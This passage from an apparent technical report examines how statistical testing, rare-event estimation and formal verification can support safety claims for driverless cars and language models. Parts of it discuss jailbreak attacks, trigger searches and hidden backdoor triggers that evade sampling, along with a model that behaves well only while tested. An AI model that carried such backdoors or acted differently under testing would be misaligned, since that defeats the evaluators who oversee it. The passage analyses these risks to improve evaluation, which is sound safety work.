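3. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the evidence can justify.

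For 95% confidence after a clean test, the required distance comes to about

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues used the human death rate as the bound p and set the goal ε at one hundredth of that rate. The table gives their results for θ of 10% and 90%, and two more values calculated from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed to show that they are at least as safe |
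|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts 90% sure needs a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance, while a sceptic needs much more. An assessor who starts 95% sure already has the required confidence and needs no test driving. The source of this initial confidence therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop, because engineers could build these without machine learning and verify them by established methods.

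With this kind of prior belief, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stronger than the goal ε. After 43 deaths, the method also requires 79 billion miles to show a rate 20% below the human one, compared with 5 billion for Kalra and Paddock's method.

Bishop and colleagues applied conservative inference to the way companies expand their driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this approach, called confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with little driving, so that a mistaken belief in the cars' safety can do only limited harm. As failure-free miles accumulate, they justify more confidence about the next stretch of driving. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider some such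 practice inevitable because safety claims made before deployment have a real chance of being wrong. Confidence bootstrapping limits the risk during expansion, but the public still bears that risk.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* gives the injury figures. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published reductions.

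| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's own crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,030 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

The injury result rests on too much data for chance to explain it. The estimate for serious crashes is less precise because it rests on about three events. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from about 85% to 99%.

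Waymo's total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that is not enough to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower death rate with 95% confidence, and according to Clubic, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The national rate also covers every kind of road, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

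The drop in serious crashes is encouraging evidence about deaths, since serious crashes include fatal ones. But deaths would have fallen by the same proportion only if fatal crashes make up the same share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. A car that avoids nearly all the usual collisions might still have a rare fault that makes it drive at full speed into something it has misread. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's entire record covers about 11 million hours. It would have to be nearly 280 times as long, without a failure, to demonstrate the aviation target.

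### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo produced these figures itself, but an independent study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that, compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

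Differences in reporting make the comparison difficult. Companies have to report minor bumps that human drivers would ignore, and the IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were comparable with human crash reports. Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human injury figures to account for unreported crashes. Without this correction, its cars would still have over 70% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

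The benchmark is also an average over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the result may not hold against a sober, attentive driver. Slow traffic also makes severe injuries less likely whoever is driving, and he notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

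None of these problems seems large enough to reverse an 82% reduction. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the city streets where they operate. This evidence has little bearing on other driverless cars. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

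### New software and new roads

The cars that drove the 271 million miles did not all run the same software, and Waymo kept expanding into new places. Waymo also reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same figure at 220 million. Over this period the company added airport trips and expanded to Atlanta, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The steady figure suggests that these changes have not made the cars much less safe so far.

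However, a running total changes slowly. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If the injury rate had doubled in those three months, the overall reduction would only have fallen from 82% to about 79%. Results for a single new city, on the other hand, are too few. Over Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so drivers of ordinary skill would have none about 30% of the time.

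Zhao and colleagues calculated how much old miles count after a change to the car or where it drives. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death that satisfy an assessor who was 90% confident at the start, and the company then updates the software or moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the change made nothing worse, all the old miles still count. If the assessor is 99% confident of that, the car needs about 19 million new miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original distance, because the assessor's 90% starting confidence was in the old version and the assessor is less confident in the new one.

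Self-driving cars can run into problems on roads that are new to them, such as freeways. According to Puresource News, a Waymo car entered an active freeway work zone in San Francisco, and police responded. Waymo then suspended freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area and three other places while it reassessed how its cars navigate construction zones.

No one could have predicted this from the city record. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, not freeways, and crash counts exclude mistakes that do not end in a collision.

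Test results are weaker evidence of reliability when failures tend to occur together. A fleet of 4,000 cars provides 4,000 times the mileage of one car, but all the cars share the same weaknesses. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative inference to trials that may not be independent, and finds that consecutive failures require even more additional testing than the same number of separate failures.

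### What changes when someone is attacking

The simple calculations assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in later use, that the system doesn't change, that trials are independent, and that testers recognise every failure. In the discussion Jones joined, Strigini agreed that such assumptions are normally wrong. He defended the calculations as a best case, because if a record is too short to support a claim even when nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic. The assumptions hold approximately for driverless taxis, but most of them fail badly for a language model under attack.

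| Assumption | Driverless taxi on familiar streets | Language model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs match later use | Roughly | No, because attackers choose the inputs |
| The system stays the same | No, but updates are usually small | No, and attackers' methods change too |
| Trials are independent | Partly, since all cars share software | No, because attackers learn and reuse what works |
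| Testers recognise failures | Usually, if the failure is a crash | Often not |

The most serious problem is that the distribution of queries isn't fixed. Three billion ordinary prompts answered without a failure would show that the model rarely fails on ordinary prompts. But if one query in a million came from an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time, attacks alone would cause one failure in every hundred million queries, ten times the rate that the test was meant to rule out. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the attackers' success rate can jump overnight without any change in the model. Testers could draw their trials from attacks instead, as FAR.AI did, but the rule of three would then bound the failure rate only for that collection of attacks.

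A company that blocks each jailbreak soon after it appears may be safer than its test results suggest. But each repair changes the system that the tests measured, so the old trials count in full only if the developer is sure that the repair made nothing worse. That certainty is hard to justify, because new attacks kept working on both Redwood's classifier and KataGo even as they became better at resisting known ones.

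If a grader misses failures at random and catches a share s of them, a test of n trials in which it finds none supports a bound of 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. FAR.AI's automatic grader missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, which would raise the bound by only about 31% if the misses were random. A grader that never recognises a certain kind of failure is much worse, because no amount of testing would reveal failures of that kind.

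Poor records can cause similar errors even without an attacker. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car's planned move. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and a log that records only "failure" does not distinguish the two. They found that even cautious guesses about the missing detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. When the monitor intervenes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so an analyst has to simulate it, and the simulation may be wrong. Language-model filters create the same problem when they stop an answer before the model finishes it.

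Prior evidence could in principle make up for a lack of trials here too, but the kind Zhao and colleagues recommend is hard to get for a chatbot. A car can have a simple backup that stops it when something comes too close, and engineers can check that backup without understanding the neural network. A chatbot's safeguards have to judge the meaning of free text, so they are usually learned models themselves, and attackers can search them for errors as well.

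## Estimating failures too rare to observe

By the rule of three, direct sampling with n trials gives little information about failure rates far below 1/n. Several methods can assess lower rates by using more information than whether each trial failed. Nearly all of them give an estimate, which can be too high or too low, rather than a guaranteed bound.

The methods also differ in what is random. In some, the inputs are random, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. In others, the prompt is fixed and the model picks each word of its answer partly at random, so it might answer a question harmlessly a million times and then harmfully once.

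### Importance sampling

Suppose that inputs x come from a distribution p, and that F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. In importance sampling, the tester draws N inputs from another distribution q, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the change with weights:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] F(x).

An input that q makes a thousand times more likely than p counts for a thousandth as much. The expected value of this sum equals the true failure probability under p, for any q that can produce every failing input.

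Sampling from q can require far fewer draws than direct sampling. If the true failure probability is one in a million, and half of the draws from q fail, all with equal weights, then 1,000 draws give a relative error of about 3%. Direct sampling would need about a billion draws for the same precision.

The method is unreliable when q rarely or never produces some kind of failure. Suppose that half of the one-in-a-million probability comes from a kind of failure that q produces only once in 100,000 draws. A run of 1,000 draws misses this kind 99% of the time and gives about half the true probability. In the other 1% of runs, the rare hit has such a large weight that the estimate is about 50 times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but almost all the estimates are too low and agree closely with each other, so the tester sees no sign of a problem. If q never produces this kind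 of failure, the estimate stays at about half the true probability however long the test runs.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It needs a score s that rises as an input gets closer to failure, such as the score of a wrong label minus that of the right one. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching L_K means failure and L₀ is minus infinity, the probability is a product:

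P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1)).

A typical version works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs and set the first threshold so that a tenth of them exceed it.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy by small random moves, rejecting any move that takes it below the threshold.
4. Set the next threshold in the same way, and continue until the inputs fail.

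Splitting reaches a one-in-a-million failure in six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 samples per step, and in the ideal case where the copies at each step are independent, each step adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. Six steps therefore give a relative error of √0.054, or about 23%, from 6,000 samples. Direct sampling would need about 18 million samples for the same precision. For a one-in-a-billion failure, splitting needs three more steps and has a relative error of about 28%, which direct sampling would need 12 billion samples to match.

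In practice, copies stay similar to their parents, so the true error is larger. The method can also miss a region of failures, as importance sampling can, if all the survivors of an early step descend from a few inputs.

Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2018 (Parulekar and Liu, 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*). The method suits images because a pixel can change slightly, but text is harder to change in small steps.

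### Rare outputs of small language models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, has made low-probability estimation one of its main research problems. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction for the next token. They used language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, with every token drawn independently.

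They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to be useful. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. The rarest values are still uncertain, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in that many inputs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that produce the target. One samples each token independently but gives more probability to tokens that push the model towards the target. The other uses the gradient to change an input one token at a time, so it can find tokens that produce the target only in combination. It adapts GCG, the search that attackers use to find trigger texts.

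The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity and never need to find an input that works. The better of them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, has three steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its internal state just before the output.
2. Split each state into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that strongly affects the target.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, and count how many of the n² artificial states would produce the target.

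About 65,000 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. The method needs only about the square root of the usual number of samples if the event depends equally on both parts, but the full number if it depends on just one. The remaining method is a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The table shows each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from Wu and Hilton's mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 10 means that estimates are typically ten times too high or too low.

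| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the gap | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Search with independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Search one token at a time | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The search methods worked best, but an error factor of 5 is still large for models this small. The figures also overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application. With more samples, the accuracy of Quadratic Logit Decomposition levelled off below that of the search methods, because the two parts of the state are uncorrelated but not independent.

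### Why estimate without an example of failure

ARC is still interested in methods that need no failing input, because importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failure, and some failures are practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability that a random input has that hash. Treating the hash as random gives 2⁻²⁵⁶.

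The other reason is that a developer can train the model to lower the estimate, if the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Training against an estimate based on the model's internal activity could reduce failures that no search has found. But if that estimate is inaccurate, training might lower it without lowering the true probability of failure.

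Parulekar and Liu combined the two approaches by applying multilevel splitting to the internal states of the same three models. A state is a list of continuous numbers, so unlike text, it can change in small steps. Their method also gives an estimate without a guarantee. It draws states from a fitted distribution, and some estimates were far too low where that distribution had the wrong tails, as with hexadecimal strings.

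They also showed that the ranking of methods depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton's main score is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, which is why the curve fitting was necessary. Parulekar and Liu's score stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

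With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting, because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Overestimates are the safer mistake when the event is a catastrophe, but the method could still underestimate the probability of a particular event.

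### Calculating from the weights

Since 2025, ARC has aimed to calculate failure probabilities from a network's structure. In a simple example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to observe a catastrophe directly, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately.

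Testers have to justify the assumption of independence from an understanding of the model. If three conditions each have a probability of one in a million, their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ if they are independent, but 10⁻⁶ if they always occur together. A tester who merely assumed independence could therefore underestimate the joint probability by a factor of up to 10¹².

ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, a calculation of this kind can always be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same running time. An algorithm would use the explanation, so it could be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand. The calculation is not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on the hundred inputs tested out of 2ⁿ, and the only other information is a rough argument that predicts an average of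 0, the estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would suggest 1. This rule matters because a model might behave well only when someone is testing it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm follows the distribution of activity from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. It describes each distribution with summary numbers called cumulants. The first two orders are the means and the covariances, and higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. They proved that, for polynomial activation functions and small enough ε, their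 best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε².

They also tested the algorithm on rare events, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities around 1.8 in a million with a typical error below 30%. Direct sampling would need about six million samples for that accuracy, over a thousand times as many. The algorithm continued to beat the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

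This is far better than anything achieved on trained language models, but random networks are a much easier case. Accuracy falls with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The guarantees also don't cover trained networks, whose weights are not random. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it also uses random networks.

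### Forecasting from the worst test results

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from tests of ordinary size. For each query in a test set, they measure the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query repeatedly. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much higher than the rest, and a larger set of queries will probably include some that are higher still.

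To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and they assume the one called Gumbel. They convert each probability into a score and take the ten highest. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. If p(n) is the failure probability of the worst of n queries, the line corresponds to

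−ln p(n) ≈ C n^(−k),

where the fit determines C and k. They found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several undesirable behaviours over up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries.

The forecast is sensitive to the value of k. Suppose that the worst of 1,000 test queries causes a failure once in a million answers, and that k is 0.1. The formula then predicts that the worst of a million queries would cause a failure about once in 1,000 answers. If k were 0.08, the prediction would be once in 2,800, and if k were 0.12, it would be once in 420. An error of this size in k would be unsurprising with only ten points, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts depend on which queries happen to be in the test set.

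The estimate depends on deployment queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries, and on the tail keeping its shape beyond the data. It can show a risk of failure in deployment even when no test answer failed, because a query's failure probability can be measured even when it is small. For example, if the failure is a short, specified answer, its probability can be computed directly from the model's word probabilities.

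### Rare answers to one prompt

Several papers from 2026 estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a fixed prompt. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities, which a tester with access to the model can read directly. This makes importance weights easy to compute, but small differences between the sampling distribution q and the original model multiply across tokens. If q gives every token a probability 5% higher than the original model does, the weight of a 100-token answer is about 1/130.

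Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from statistical physics to estimate, for instance, how often a story-writing model with 8 million parameters writes a very hard-to-read story. They made such stories more likely by multiplying the probability of each story by e^(−λφ), where φ measures reading difficulty and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. To sample from the new distribution, they repeatedly cut a story short, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result. Combining samples from several values of λ gives an estimate of how often such stories occur, with a confidence interval. The interval reflects randomness in the samples but can't account for kinds of story that the search never reached.

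*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) creates q by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. The training needs a smooth signal that points towards the event, but no examples of the event. The penalty becomes stronger if a few answers start to dominate the importance weights.

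They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was a particular token appearing in the answer, with a probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On the smaller model, estimates from 128 samples each fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs, averaged over events rarer than 10⁻⁷. In this comparison, Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

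This is the most impressive result so far on trained language models, but it is still an estimate. An error of a factor of 16 in either direction is enough to confuse a system that meets a strict target with one that badly misses it. The check for dominant weights covers only answers that the copy produced. If training teaches the copy to reach the event by one route and neglects another, the weights can look stable while the estimate is too low. The events also had known probabilities and precise definitions, unlike most harms that developers care about.

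Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for a second model with a relative of multilevel splitting:

1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N, and let the original model write the first part of each.
2. Group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, judging from the model's internal state.
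3. Copy or drop answers until the groups are about equal in size, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. Let the model continue, and repeat until the answers are complete.
5. Add up the weights of the answers in which the event occurred.

If 2 of 100 partial answers look dangerous, for example, they become 50 copies with a weight of 0.0004 each, and the other 98 are reduced to 50 with a weight of 0.0196 each. Half of the model's computation then goes to continuing the dangerous-looking answers.

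Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is exactly unbiased, however poor the grouping. They also found the method more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, such as estimating how often a model writes toxic stories, with both small and large models. Because every answer comes from the original model, testers can reuse the samples if they change the definition of the event. But an unbiased method can still be useless in practice, such as one that returns zero in 999 of 1,000 runs and a thousand times the true probability in the other. A good grouping keeps the estimates close to the truth, but the internal state is not guaranteed to provide one.

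### A guaranteed lower bound

Of these methods, only the one in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed bound. It treats all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of reaching a branch is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Once a partial answer is harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful too.

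The algorithm searches the tree of possible answers, favouring tokens that match an internal direction associated with harmful answers, and adds up the probabilities of the separate harmful branches it finds. If the classifier or person labelling the answers is right, this total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because unexplored branches can only add to it. A poor search makes the bound weaker but doesn't invalidate it. For example, if the search finds a thousand different harmful answers with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer is at least one in a million.

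A lower bound can only show that a model is unsafe, so a safety claim needs an upper bound. Nazeri and colleagues get one from ordinary sampling. With no harmful answers in n samples, their formula gives an upper bound of about 5.3/n at 99% confidence, which is the rule of three with a stricter confidence level. Exploring the tree could in principle also give a guaranteed upper bound. But to show that harm is rarer than one in a million, the search would have to reach harmless answers with a combined probability of at least 99.9999%, which is infeasible for long answers because there are far too many possibilities.

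### Failures without near misses

All these methods depend on an assumed distribution, a gradual path to failure, or both. Neither helps with an isolated failure, such as one caused by a planted trigger. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves only when the hash of its input starts with 40 zero bits. An input whose hash starts with 39 zero bits gets a normal answer, so a splitting method has no rising score to follow, and a gradient gives no useful direction. The part of the model that misbehaves stays inactive on all the samples, so a distribution fitted to them contains no information about it. The ten most dangerous test queries don't help either, because their failures are unrelated to the trigger.

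In principle, an algorithm could calculate the correct probability, 2⁻⁴⁰, from the weights by recognising the hash check and treating the hash as random. But it would have to recognise the check first, and cryptographers have shown how a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor in some kinds of model. In an overview of the research programme, an ARC researcher concedes that standard analysis of the weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had deliberately obfuscated them. ARC proposes to watch the training instead and record each piece of structure as it forms. This is still mostly a plan, and it can't help a customer who receives only the finished model.

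Even the correct value of 2⁻⁴⁰ applies only to inputs chosen without regard to the trigger, not to attacks. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in deployment. If the estimate is correct and the distribution gives each input at least c times its probability in deployment, the failure rate in deployment is at most the estimated rate divided by c.

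For attacks, however, c can be extremely small. Suppose the broad distribution picks 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each text then has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, but an attacker who has found a trigger can send it every time. Ruling out such an attack would require an estimated failure rate below 10⁻⁹⁴. The rarest events in the tests on trained language models had probabilities of about 10⁻⁹.

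## Proving that no bad input exists

A proof that covers every allowed input would rule out even a trigger that appears once in a trillion inputs. Formal verification is the search for such a proof. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of allowed inputs and a specification, which states precisely what the outputs must satisfy. If it succeeds, it either finds a counterexample, meaning an allowed input that breaks the specification, or produces a certificate that none exists. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) that a test that finds n failing inputs shows only that at least n exist, while security requires an upper limit on their number.

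### Bounding and splitting

The basic method is easiest to follow on a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU(x) is max(0, x), so y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The simplest tool is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network with a range. If x is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out values of y above 1.5.

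Splitting the inputs at x = 0 proves that y never exceeds 1.5. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is between 0 and 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0, and y is again between 0 and 1. These two cases cover every allowed input.

The general method, branch and bound, repeats these steps:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the whole set of inputs.
2. If the bounds satisfy the specification, the set is safe.
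3. If they don't, search the set for a counterexample, for instance with PGD.
4. If the search finds nothing, split the set in two and start again on each part.

The bounds may be too wide, which only causes more splitting, but they must never be too narrow, because the certificate could then be false. A verifier that stops before step 4 is fast but often ends without an answer. One that keeps splitting, if necessary until every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, will eventually answer any question about a ReLU network. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, and because verification is NP-hard, some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable in the worst case.

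Splitting the inputs has a similar problem, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 pieces, but halving each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture gives about 10⁹²⁵. Verifiers therefore tend to split the inputs of small control networks and the ReLUs of larger networks.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex works with equations instead of ranges. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. At first, the output variable doesn't have to match the ReLU of the input. Reluplex then fixes these mismatches one ReLU at a time. It considers a ReLU's active and inactive states separately only if repeated fixes fail, which avoids most of the possible cases.

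Its main test was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system has 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and gives a score to each of five possible instructions. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that a network never gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

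Reluplex needed between seconds and days for each check, and some checks never finished. Verifiers have since become much faster. In the latest annual contest for verifiers, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They produced 139 certificates and 47 counterexamples.

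This kind of certificate is about as strong as evidence about a trained model can be, since it covers every combination of the five inputs in the stated ranges. It was possible because the inputs are physical quantities and engineers could express what the network must not do in a few inequalities. The certificate does not cover the sensors that supply the inputs.

### Tighter bounds

Intervals failed in the first example because they let both ReLUs reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Modern verifiers avoid much of this waste by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. If a ReLU's input x lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

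λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the sum is at most 1. That proves the property without any splitting.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the leading family of these methods. CROWN carries the lines back through all the layers, so the final bounds are linear functions of the original input. Its successor, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes λ. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 is never negative when x is between −1 and 1, but a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of only −0.5. A slope of 0.5 gives the exact minimum, 0. β-CROWN builds the splits into the bounds, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of cases at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines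 all of these methods.

The advantage of linear bounds over intervals grows with network depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some linear bounds inside networks with intervals. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. They were still correct, but bounds that wide are unlikely to prove anything useful.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

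The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 93.8%. It proved that no bad input exists in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92.1%. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Cases | Settled by the winner |
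|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Image classifier, ImageNet | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

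The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network was fully solved, but in some of its cases only a single pixel could change. The vision transformers were harder, even though they are about two thousand times smaller and the attacker could shift each colour value by only 1 step out of 255. This is partly because transformers multiply and normalise their internal numbers, and straight lines approximate those operations less well than they approximate ReLUs. The designers of several image benchmarks had also removed the easiest cases, so these percentages don't show how many ordinary pictures a verifier could certify.

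Verifiers are software, and some of their answers were wrong. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from one tool and 58 from another that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. A tool called ACT reported certificates for all 200 vision-transformer cases, while the winner managed only 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark excludes most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "safe" could go undetected. ACT also had ten invalid answers on other benchmarks.

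Rounding creates a subtler gap, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds at every step. The two can therefore give different results near a boundary. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every certificate, so that a separate program can check it.

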